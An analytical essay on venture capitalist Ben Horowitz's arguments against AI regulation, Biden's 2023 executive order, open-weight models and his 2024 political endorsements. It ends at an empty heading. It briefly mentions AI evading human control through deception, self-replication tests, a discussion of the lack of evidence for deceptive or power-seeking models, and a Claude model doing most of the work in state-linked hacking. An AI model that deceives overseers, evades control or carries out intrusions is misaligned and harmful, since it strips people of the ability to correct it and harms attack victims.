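# Ben Horowitz on AI regulation and his 2024 endorsement of Donald Trump

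## Who is Ben Horowitz, and what was his position before the 2024 campaign?

Ben Horowitz is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which he founded with Marc Andreessen in 2009. The firm buys stakes in young technology companies. In December 2023 he announced that it would start spending money on elections. In July 2024 he backed Donald Trump for president, partly because of AI policy, and that October he announced a donation to Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris. By 2026 the Trump administration had begun to restrict AI models. The record of Horowitz's views on AI rules before late 2023 is thin, so it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind during this period.

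Horowitz's firm, a16z, has a financial stake in most questions of technology policy. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission to the US government, describes the firm as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers, with holdings in numerous AI companies. ("Open source" in these debates usually means open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it.) a16z is also a large investor in cryptocurrency companies. Horowitz may be right when he objects to a rule on open models or crypto, but such a rule could also lower the value of his firm's investments.

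He also talks about policy on "The Ben & Marc Show", a podcast with Andreessen. The earliest episode on the firm's list, a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, dates from August 2023. The two men's remarks are easy to confuse. For example, it was Andreessen who complained that big AI companies "want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported that July.

### What he had said and given by late 2023

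Horowitz made his fullest early statement in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, a podcast episode with Andreessen from 21 October 2023. They discussed Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay in praise of markets and technology. A listener asked how to keep human corruption out of advanced technologies, and Horowitz cited the banking crisis in his answer. He said everybody had meant to reduce the country's reliance on giant banks, but the banks got bigger.

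Horowitz explained this as a case of "Baptists and bootleggers" in the transcript that appears as StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026). Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans kept legal sellers out of the market. In his version, government officials are the Baptists and large incumbent companies are the bootleggers. The companies play up dangers he called "real but small", the officials believe them, and the new technology stops. He thought this had already happened in energy and now threatened AI and crypto.

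To explain how markets prevent monopolies, Horowitz pointed to Google, which had invented much of the new AI technology and then let OpenAI get ahead. He argued that old, large companies adapt slowly, so the way to break an AI monopoly is to leave new companies and open-source AI free to compete. But later in the episode he said that a free society needs a state to preserve its values, and that having no public sector at all "can quickly go to anarchy".

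This is more a general theory of how regulation goes wrong than a position on any particular AI rule. But the firm had already backed open models in July 2023, when two of its partners, Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein, signed a statement supporting Meta's open approach to AI (Meta, 2023).

Neither Horowitz nor his wife Felicia had donated to a Republican before 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ben and Felicia Horowitz's political pivot from liberal darlings to Trump backers*. By May 2024, federal records showed 123 donations from him, of which 82 went to Republican candidates or committees, including J. D. Vance, Elise Stefanik and Ted Cruz, so all 82 must date from 2022 or later. The Examiner counted donations, not dollars, so the figure is a rough guide, but it suggests that his move toward Republicans began before there was any federal AI order to object to. Republican politics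 were already familiar to him, since his father was the conservative writer David Horowitz.

Crypto had also led Horowitz to spend money on politics. LittleSis' *GMI PAC, Inc* lists him, Andreessen and a16z among the donors to a crypto-industry political committee, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### The 2023 Biden AI order

On 30 October 2023, nine days after the techno-optimist episode, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ran to about 20,000 words and covered topics from visas to watermarks. The part that mattered most to a16z concerned "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, work across many contexts, and perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose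 a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards against such uses still met the definition.

Those abilities are hard to establish in advance, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy, measured in floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing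 power. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

Developers of such models had to tell the government, on a continuing basis:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results

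Until official testing guidance existed, the third item required the company to hand over whatever it had found about biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Biden demanded all this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Analysts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called this a significant overreach, arguing that earlier presidents had used the Act to address tangible supply and production crises, not to regulate a technology. Someone could object to this use of the Act and still think the reports were a good idea.

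Biden's executive order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, let officials veto one, or ban open weights. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report on the risks of open-weight models (such as users removing safeguards), their benefits to innovation and safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international responses. When NTIA, the Commerce agency in charge, opened its consultation in 2024, the harms it raised included non-consensual intimate images and mass disinformation. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, called the text "good news on paper" for open models but cautioned that much would depend on the details. Biden had also made it stated policy to keep the AI market open to small developers and entrepreneurs.

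a16z was not reassured. Within days it sent Biden a letter, with Horowitz and Andreessen among the signatories. The Press Herald listed others, among them the heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify, and quoted Casado's two main complaints: reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and the order could hurt the open-source community. Another signatory, McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, put the weight on the order's definitions, which he thought broad enough to stifle open development. Both men were worried mostly about where the rules might lead. The immediate burden was paperwork for whoever trained the very largest models.

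### "Politics and the Future"

On 14 December, six weeks after the order, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would "for the first time" get involved in politics by supporting candidates. He opened the essay by arguing that good regulation of the internet in the 1990s let an industry thrive while protecting consumers, whereas "misguided and politicized" regulation of nuclear power killed an industry and made climate change worse. On the podcast in October, Andreessen had called the effective ban on civilian reactors the biggest policy mistake of his lifetime, and Horowitz had agreed that nuclear was far safer than oil or coal.

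This argument is incomplete. Horowitz named no internet statute and did not explain what made the 1990s rules good, so a legislator would not learn from him how to follow that precedent. He also did not explain why AI should resemble the internet more than a reactor, which is more or less the point in dispute.

Horowitz pledged that the firm would support candidates who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". "We are non-partisan, one issue voters," he wrote. He argued that Big Tech already had plenty of representation in Washington and used it to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, so startups needed their own voice.

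He made one concrete demand on AI, writing that government should make it obey the same laws and rules as everyone else, but without "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". The underlying principle is that law should govern what people do with AI but not how they build it. He did not mention Biden or the executive order, but "FLOPs" almost certainly refers to the order's 10^26 threshold.

Horowitz's disagreement with Biden's order was narrower than his tone suggests. Biden, too, had written that using AI does not excuse organisations from their existing legal obligations. They disagreed about whether government may require anything of a developer before a model has done harm.

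In 2023, Horowitz accepted some regulation. He praised the internet rules and asked for "clear regulation to eliminate bad actors" in crypto. He wanted existing law to apply to AI, but the essay did not commit him to supporting any new AI measures.

The essay's phrase "for the first time" is accurate at most for an organised programme by the firm, given the founders' own earlier donations and the GMI PAC money. Horowitz wrote as "we" throughout, including in his promise about how "every penny we donate" would be spent. The standard notice beneath the post attributes its views to individual staff, not to a16z's management company, but for practical purposes the essay stated the firm's policy under his name.

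### The criticism, and what the founders did next

The first substantial criticism came within a week from Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, Karpf (2023) saw nothing new in a large company announcing that it would fund candidates who would help its investments and oppose those who might hurt them. He invited readers to find a corporate political committee that behaves differently. He also named two a16z investments that he thought deserved a regulator's attention. One was Civitai, a marketplace for AI models where users could earn money for making non-consensual deepfake pornography, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media. The other was Axie Infinity, a crypto game that he called a Ponzi scheme and blamed for serious losses among players in the Philippines.

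Karpf is persuasive on motive. a16z invests in AI, crypto and biotechnology, and its "one issue" covers all three, so it is hard to separate the principle in its pledge from the firm's financial interests. His charge of hypocrisy over regulatory capture is weaker. Capture means using rules to shut out competitors, whereas a16z was mostly asking for fewer rules, which would help its rivals' startups as well as its own. Its position is still open to criticism as ordinary self-interested lobbying.

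Horowitz met lawmakers and White House officials in Washington around the start of February 2024, so he was still trying to persuade the Biden administration. In an interview with Axios (2024), he called parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software, and said the FLOP threshold was too difficult to enforce. He took some of the blame himself, saying "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough". The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the open-source provisions well, because they only ordered a consultation. It makes more sense as a prediction that the consultation would lead to restrictions, which many open-source developers feared at the time.

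He also proposed a different way to tell authentic content from fakes, one of the problems the order addressed. Content would carry a digital key checked by thousands of validators, so that nobody has to trust a single company or administration. This is essentially a blockchain design, so it is another case where his policy advice coincides with his firm's investments.

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) devoted a full episode of The Ben & Marc Show, *Politics & the Future of Tech*, to the subject on 2 April 2024. They argued that Big Tech's political interests often conflict with a good technological future and that the country needs decentralised AI. Horowitz said that if America is to be America in a hundred years, "we have to get this right". The episode's notes refer listeners to the December essay, and the position is recognisably the same, though Big Tech's lobbying is now more central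 to it.

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) came closest to answering critics like Karpf that July, when they restated the pledge in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They wrote that the firm's political work was "entirely focused" on defending technology startups and that the firm stayed out of fights that did not directly affect startups. They did not deny the firm's self-interest, but argued that startups are critical to American technological supremacy, so what is good for a16z's companies is good for the country.

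By then, Fortune (2024) reported from OpenSecrets figures, the founders ranked among the ten biggest donors of the 2024 election cycle, at more than $24 million each, counting gifts through the firm. The biggest recipient was Fairshake, a nonpartisan committee that judges candidates on cryptocurrency, which received $44 million from a16z. That is consistent with the non-partisan half of the pledge. Most of the money Horowitz and his partner put into politics before the Trump endorsement therefore went to crypto and had little directly to do with AI.

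## What are his arguments against regulating AI models, and how well do they hold up?

Horowitz has argued against regulating AI models mostly in brief remarks in interviews and podcasts. He repeatedly makes four arguments: that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves, that open models make AI safer and more competitive, that secrecy will not keep America ahead of China, and that it is too early to write rules for catastrophes nobody has seen.

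### Regulating uses instead of models

In his 2023 essay, Horowitz asked the government not to regulate "math". He explained this in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026) when asked about a White House meeting during Biden's term. He recalled telling an official that AI is mathematics at its core, so restricting models means either outlawing parts of mathematics or "saying you can't do enough math". By his account, the official replied that the government could do that because it had classified areas of nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz said the reply shocked him.

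A plan to classify AI research would be a good reason for alarm, though this account of one is one side's memory of a private conversation. The broader argument that models shouldn't be regulated because they are mathematics would also rule out regulating banking software and computer viruses, which are mathematics at their core and which governments already regulate. Horowitz's own preferred rules would restrict calculations too, since a law against discriminatory lending forbids a bank to run certain calculations for a certain purpose. Biden's order only required a report above a certain amount of computation.

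A better version of the argument is that harm comes from conduct, that existing law already covers most harmful conduct, and that a rule on training burdens harmless developers along with dangerous ones. But laws against misuse mostly work by punishing someone after the harm is done, which does little good if the offender can't be traced or the damage is too great for anyone to compensate. In those cases, the developer may be the only party who could have found the problem in time.

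How heavy the burden was depends on whom the order's threshold of 10^26 operations reached. A standard rule of thumb puts training FLOPs at about 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024:

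6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold. With the same data, a developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training would take 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, at around 2 × 10^25 operations. So in 2023–24 the general threshold was higher than the compute used to train even the richest laboratories' known models, and far higher than an ordinary startup would have reached.

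A small company could afford to reach the order's lower threshold for biological models. On the same assumptions, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000. EvolutionaryScale, a startup, used about ten times that much computation for the protein model it announced in 2024. Horowitz would have had a stronger case if he had complained about this threshold, but he talked about FLOP thresholds in general.

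a16z made a similar complaint about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. In a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, pointed out that it was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train, and accused the firm of misdescribing it. The firm had claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for the hazards in the bill, when the text asked for "reasonable assurance".

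Horowitz has a good technical objection to thresholds. In a July 2024 podcast excerpted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he mocked White House officials who thought only a few companies could field big models and had apparently "never heard of distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of its ability at lower cost. A distilled model could be dangerous and still fall far below the order's threshold of 10^26. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time. But these are reasons to revise the threshold or to test directly for dangerous abilities, and the distillation point implies that the order covered too few models.

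Horowitz came closest to describing rules he would accept in *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement with Andreessen and two Microsoft leaders, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. They published it on 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election. They wanted regulation to focus on "the application and misuse of technology" and to go ahead only if its benefits outweigh its costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to startups. They asked government to protect open models, release public data sets, buy more from startups and pay for retraining. They also opposed using copyright law to stop machines from learning from data.

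A cost-benefit test would still allow some regulation, and a reporting rule for the very largest models might pass it. But the four men named no AI safety rule that would pass, and they wanted laws on AI harm to focus on "bad actors", which leaves out damage a model does without a malicious user. Microsoft's signature is also a little awkward for Horowitz. He had accused Big Tech of seeking rules that would shut startups out, but Microsoft was asking for the same light rules as he was.

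### Open models and the "black box"

The economic case for open models is probably Horowitz's strongest argument. A startup can download an open model, adapt it and keep using it whatever the supplier does next. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes coding and legal companies that build on open models because they cannot afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices. It also reports that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve someone else's model. Open models also help researchers. a16z told a House of Lords committee, in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, that academics cannot afford to train large models and would have little part in the field without open ones. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged the British government to avoid policies that limit open-source development,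 according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

Horowitz also thinks openness makes AI more secure, and he still held that view in a July 2026 discussion of the push to restrict open models (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). Andreessen has made the same argument, telling the economist Tyler Cowen that it is "really hard to do security without open source" (Cowen, 2024, *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*). The idea comes from ordinary software, where anyone can read published code and many readers find more flaws than a few.

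The comparison is only partly sound. A programmer can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and having them isn't enough to explain why the model behaves as it does. Outsiders can test an open model thoroughly, but they can't inspect it line by line for bad intentions.

a16z told two governments that researchers had overcome this problem. In its 2023 letter to Biden, which Horowitz signed, and again in its evidence to the Lords, the firm acknowledged that safety advocates worry about the "black box" nature of AI. It then claimed that unspecified "recent advancements" had "resolved this issue", which ensured the integrity of open-source models. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page by critics of AI development, reproduces the passage.

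The claim was false. Neel Nanda, who leads work at Google DeepMind on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that. Casado, the a16z partner, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later admitted it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, another signatory, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread the letter. *If Anyone Builds It* reported no known attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the claim with either government. Horowitz may not have read the sentence closely either, but the letter was his firm's, and its argument for the safety of open models rested partly on that claim.

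Researchers have learned a lot since then, but they still don't fully understand how AI models work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His company had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3%. Researchers had also traced some steps of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated "Texas" and then "Austin". Amodei hoped that by 2027 such methods would reliably detect most problems in models. In September 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai, Nanda and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gave a long list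 of unsolved problems. A June 2026 blog post by the investor SignalFire, *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, still cited reports of researchers struggling to map models.

Still, open weights help with this research. If Anyone Builds It describes how Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Outsiders could do this because Meta had published the weights. So a16z was wrong that the problem had been solved, but it could fairly have argued that open models would help solve it.

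The most serious objection to open models is that nobody can recall them. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for abuse, repair a fault or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies, and users can train the safeguards away. a16z cited the same lack of control in opposing SB 1047, warning that the bill's emergency shutdown rule would kill open-source AI because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies. Wiener replied, as Lovely reports, that the bill never required developers to shut down derivative models outside their control. That answers the firm's complaint, but developers would still have no way to shut down those copies.

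Whether this risk matters depends on what the model can do. For a weak model, the benefits of openness easily outweigh it. Lambert and Xu, who strongly defend open models, accept that it is "worth monitoring" the security of any that match the best closed ones. Horowitz would be more convincing if he also named a level of ability at which open models warrant concern.

### Secrecy, openness and China

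In a talk that Columbia Business School wrote up in November 2025, Horowitz argued that secrecy could not keep America ahead of China in AI, since even the Manhattan Project could not keep out spies. He thought the US should compete as an open society by letting everybody contribute to the technology. He also thought America had fallen behind China in open models, and that because models carry values, the leader in them will have great influence on the world's culture.

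In the notes to its April 2026 episode *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z later put this more crudely, calling secrecy a "delusion" because of the number of Chinese citizens working at Google and OpenAI. Horowitz had been more careful the previous October, when he told Garfinkle (2025), in *Ben Horowitz and Raghu Raghuram on AI, politics, and the questions they*, that relations with China were the biggest question to which he had no easy answer, and that many Chinese nationals in the US were helping a16z's companies.

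The history of the atomic bomb supports Horowitz less than he thinks. In the AWG interview he said the Russians had copied even the trigger mechanism, so classification "didn't do anything positive". But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies shortened the American lead without eliminating it, and four years would be an enormous lead in AI. Amodei argues that a lead of even one or two years could give researchers time to learn how to inspect powerful models. He would secure that lead through export controls on chips, which a spy would still need in order to use a stolen training method. Laboratories that leak could also improve their security.

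Publishing a model gives it to rivals too. Horowitz answers that rivals would get the technology anyway, while openness brings in more contributors at home. His argument works only if secrecy fails quickly and almost completely. If a secret would last a year, publishing on the first day gives up a year's advantage, and supporters of openness need to show that the extra contributors are worth more than that.

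The evidence on adoption supports Horowitz's description of the market better than his conclusions. According to the notes to that April episode, DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, is inside "every major US company and university lab". That is surely an exaggeration, and the firm offered no figures. Lambert and Xu do say that American companies use Chinese open models every day, and they cite Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, in defence of the practice, but they give examples rather than market shares. Those examples also show openness helping a rival, however, since American startups are profiting from work that Chinese laboratories paid for.

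They are weaker evidence of the spread of values. A company that uses a Chinese model to write code will rarely ask it about Tiananmen Square. Lambert and Xu also note that engineers can tune unwanted behaviour such as censorship out of an open model. Many users will keep the defaults, so Horowitz's worry has some merit, but such behaviour is easier to correct in open models than in closed ones.

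Sebastian Mallaby, an economics fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Horowitz that the AI race is about more than who builds the best model. In the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), he argued that the outcome may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. By that measure, an American company that uses DeepSeek well is helping America win, whereas Horowitz would count it as a gain for Chinese influence.

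The firm's notes also blame Biden's team for playing "Manhattan Project with closed models". But OpenAI and Google had their own commercial reasons for keeping their models closed, and Biden's order did not require it.

### The 500 mph car

Horowitz's best-known remarks on existential risk come from *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the 16 July 2024 episode in which the two founders backed Trump. In Techdirt's extracts, he said Trump had called AI "very scary" but thought America had to beat China to it, a view Horowitz considered more correct than the White House's. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said. He compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and that nobody can control. He added that nobody had built anything "on the way to sentience" and that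 fear of such a model would deprive children of AI tutors.

Biden had not outlawed anything, so the analogy is an exaggeration. A closer one would be a rule requiring makers of the most powerful engines to tell the government how their brakes performed in tests. Car law also does little to support Horowitz's first argument, because governments regulate the design of cars as well as the behaviour of drivers. It does support him on timing, since most safety standards came decades after the first cars, when people knew a good deal about how cars kill. But a country can learn from car crashes because each one kills only a few people, and nobody could learn from human extinction in this way.

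An AI model doesn't have to be sentient, or able to feel, to be dangerous. Viruses cause epidemics without feeling anything, and a model could likewise break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Horowitz could therefore be right that models aren't sentient, and the danger would be the same.

Horowitz had a stronger case for doubting that anyone had observed the worst risks. Amodei, who takes those risks seriously, wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power, and he sympathised with those who found the theoretical case unconvincing. He thought the evidence was lacking partly because researchers could not see inside a model to catch it thinking deceitful thoughts. Horowitz had warned in October 2023, in the StationLM transcript, against people who find a problem with a new technology and conclude "we have to stop the new technology".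 In 2024 it was reasonable to want more evidence before imposing costly rules, but less reasonable to want it before asking for test results.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found that the model was substantially better at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

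Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state, and said that Claude did most of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points.

Hacking meets Horowitz's test as he stated it, though human extinction does not. He could argue that existing law is enough because hacking is already a crime, but American courts can do little about hackers who work for a foreign government. A law aimed at bad actors also might not cover an AI agent that broke into a system without anybody telling it to. Testing models for hacking ability before release, and reporting the results, would address the problem more directly. Biden's order had required companies to report such results for the largest models.

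Waiting for harm is also riskier with open models than with closed ones. Anthropic could limit access to Mythos Preview because it held the only weights. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities, a rule passed after the first serious attack can stop the next release but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

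## Why did he back Trump in July 2024 and give to Harris in October?

Horowitz said he backed Trump because of three policy issues: crypto, AI and a proposed tax on investment gains. He and Andreessen had raised all three in "The Little Tech Agenda" on 5 July 2024, eleven days before the endorsement. Horowitz gave a personal reason for donating to Harris.

### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz said their firm would support politicians who support startups, oppose those who oppose startups, and work "in good faith" with those in the middle who had concerns. It would not consider a politician's party or views on other subjects.

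The founders made six charges against the federal government:

- Agencies were using investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies were getting permission to do the same to AI.
- Agencies were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disliked.
- Agencies were stopping big companies from buying startups.
- Federal purchasing, especially in defence, favoured large incumbents.
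- The government was proposing to tax unrealized capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold.

One of the founders' six charges is about AI, and they make it in a single sentence without an example. They do not mention Biden's order, compute thresholds or open models. They bring up AI again in their list of hopes, but as a tool for rebuilding American manufacturing and equipping the military.

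Trump was a poor fit for some of the agenda. The founders wanted more high-skilled immigration, and Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* recalled that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had protested Trump's first-term immigration policies at San Francisco Airport. They also wanted big companies to be free to buy startups, but Trump's running mate, J. D. Vance, had praised Biden's competition regulator, Lina Khan, for trying to rein in Big Tech. Anyone judging the candidates on the whole agenda would have had to weigh these points against Trump's promises on crypto, AI and tax.

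### The endorsement

The founders announced their choice on 16 July in an episode of their podcast. According to extracts in Techdirt, Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Trump "10 days ago" at Bedminster, Trump's golf club in New Jersey. They also discussed the 13 July attempt on Trump's life, so they must have recorded the episode between then and the 16th. The dinner therefore took place within about two days, before or after, of the agenda in which they promised to judge politicians without regard to party.

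Hetzner reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that the founders gave three reasons for their endorsement, which were taxes, AI and crypto. Andreessen made most of the argument about taxes, which he called "the final straw for me". Biden's Treasury had proposed a 25% minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, counting their unrealized gains as income. Andreessen argued that founders would have to keep selling pieces of their companies to pay it. If a founder's shares rose by $200 million on paper, the bill could reach $50 million in cash. He predicted that venture capital would end, and Horowitz added, "Presto chango, we're Argentina."

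The Treasury's plan partly dealt with this problem. People with less than a fifth of their wealth in tradeable assets could leave their private shares out of the yearly calculation and pay the tax, plus an extra charge, when they sold. Congress would also have had to pass the tax, and Republicans controlled the House. Still, it was a real proposal aimed at people like Horowitz and the founders he invests in.

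On crypto, Andreessen described "a brutal assault on a nascent industry". This complaint had the most government action behind it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was pursuing crypto companies case by case. Biden had also vetoed a measure to make it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, even though some Senate Democrats had voted for it.

Andreessen warned that Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. He read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order and support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", and said he and Horowitz had confirmed it with Trump at dinner. Horowitz replied, "That sounds like a good plan to me!" Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but in the extracts Andreessen says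 only that they confirmed what was in it.

The public has only Horowitz's word for Trump's remark that AI is "very scary" but America has to win. Even if Horowitz reported it accurately, it isn't a promise of light regulation. Horowitz seems to have taken it as one, but a president who finds AI frightening and wants to beat China might take close control of the laboratories rather than leave them alone.

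AI was a real reason for the endorsement, but I doubt it would have been enough without crypto and tax. For Andreessen, by his own account, it probably came behind tax. It may have mattered more to Horowitz, who told listeners that Europe had eliminated almost all innovation by "trying to stop the future before it happens", and that this was "probably the most concerning thing for me". Hetzner reports the remark as part of the case on AI. But the firm's political money had gone mainly to crypto, and Biden's government had done more damage to its crypto investments than to any others.

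### The White House meetings

In the episode, one of the founders said they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. He said of Biden, "We attempted and failed." Techdirt does not label the speaker, but he was presumably Horowitz, because he refers to "Mark" in the third person. The founders had also asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, without success.

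Andreessen said that when he and Horowitz told officials that regulating AI as a technology could mean banning kinds of mathematics, one replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era. According to Andreessen, who called his account "verbatim", the official added that it would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

That December, after Trump had won, Andreessen described meetings in May 2024 at which officials had told the two men, "don't fund AI startups". TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew whom he had met or how the others there remembered the meetings, and that Andreessen had been warning against AI regulation since June 2023. So the meetings can't have started his opposition to regulation, though they may well have strengthened it.

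Horowitz has confirmed part of this. When AWG asked him on 13 February 2026 about "plans to classify AI progress", he answered by recounting the exchange about outlawing mathematics, in which the official told him, "Yes, we can do that." Horowitz did not name the official.

The two accounts agree on the comparison with nuclear physics but differ on what the official threatened. Andreessen says the official described what the government *would* do, while Horowitz says he described what it *could* do, in reply to a provocative argument. The official may have thought the government had this power without planning to use it. Horowitz's account is also weak corroboration, because he is Andreessen's business partner and gave it nineteen months after Andreessen had told the story in public.

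In July 2024 Horowitz complained that White House officials thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important". That was a common forecast in 2024, because training the largest models cost so much. An official who believed it might tell an investor not to fund AI startups and mean it as investment advice. Andreessen took it as a plan to put AI under government control.

The journalist Bari Weiss put Andreessen's claim to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that Altman disagreed, saying he had been in meetings with the administration and had never heard of such a plan. Altman wasn't neutral, since OpenAI would have been one of the few companies to gain from it.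 Officials may also have spoken differently to him.

The administration's published policy also counts against the claim. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the endorsement, the Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models that Biden's executive order had required. The report advised the government to monitor the models' risks but not to restrict those then available. An administration that meant to confine AI to two or three companies would have had little reason to publish that advice.

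In March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Sacks did not work for Biden, and the staff's later jobs are not evidence of what they said in 2024.

The meetings almost certainly took place, and an official probably made some comparison with nuclear secrecy. The idea isn't absurd, since until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. But the claim that Biden's team planned to classify mathematics or shut out AI startups rests on the founders' word, mostly Andreessen's.

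### The Harris letter

Biden left the race on 21 July, five days after the endorsement, and Harris replaced him. On 4 October, Horowitz emailed his staff that he and his wife Felicia would make "a significant donation to entities who support the Harris Walz campaign". Axios' *Scoop* published the full email.

He gave friendship as his reason for donating to Harris. The couple had known her for more than ten years, and she had helped with events at his house in the firm's early days. He had talked to her and her team several times about their likely technology policies and said he was encouraged by his "belief in her". But they had not yet stated a policy, so the firm would not change its position. He repeated that the Biden administration had been "exceptionally destructive on tech policy", above all on crypto and AI, and hoped that Harris would be much better.

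Axios called this a change of heart, which overstates what the letter said. Horowitz did not withdraw his support for Trump or revise anything he had said about AI. Business Insider's *VC power player Ben Horowitz says he'll donate to Kamala Harris* (2024) noted that he did not say he would endorse Harris or vote for her.

The letter is hard to reconcile with the one-issue pledge of 2023. Horowitz got around the conflict by separating his own giving from the firm's position. He had not made that distinction in July, when he justified his gift to Trump's side, which was also personal, by what was good for startups.

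### What he gave

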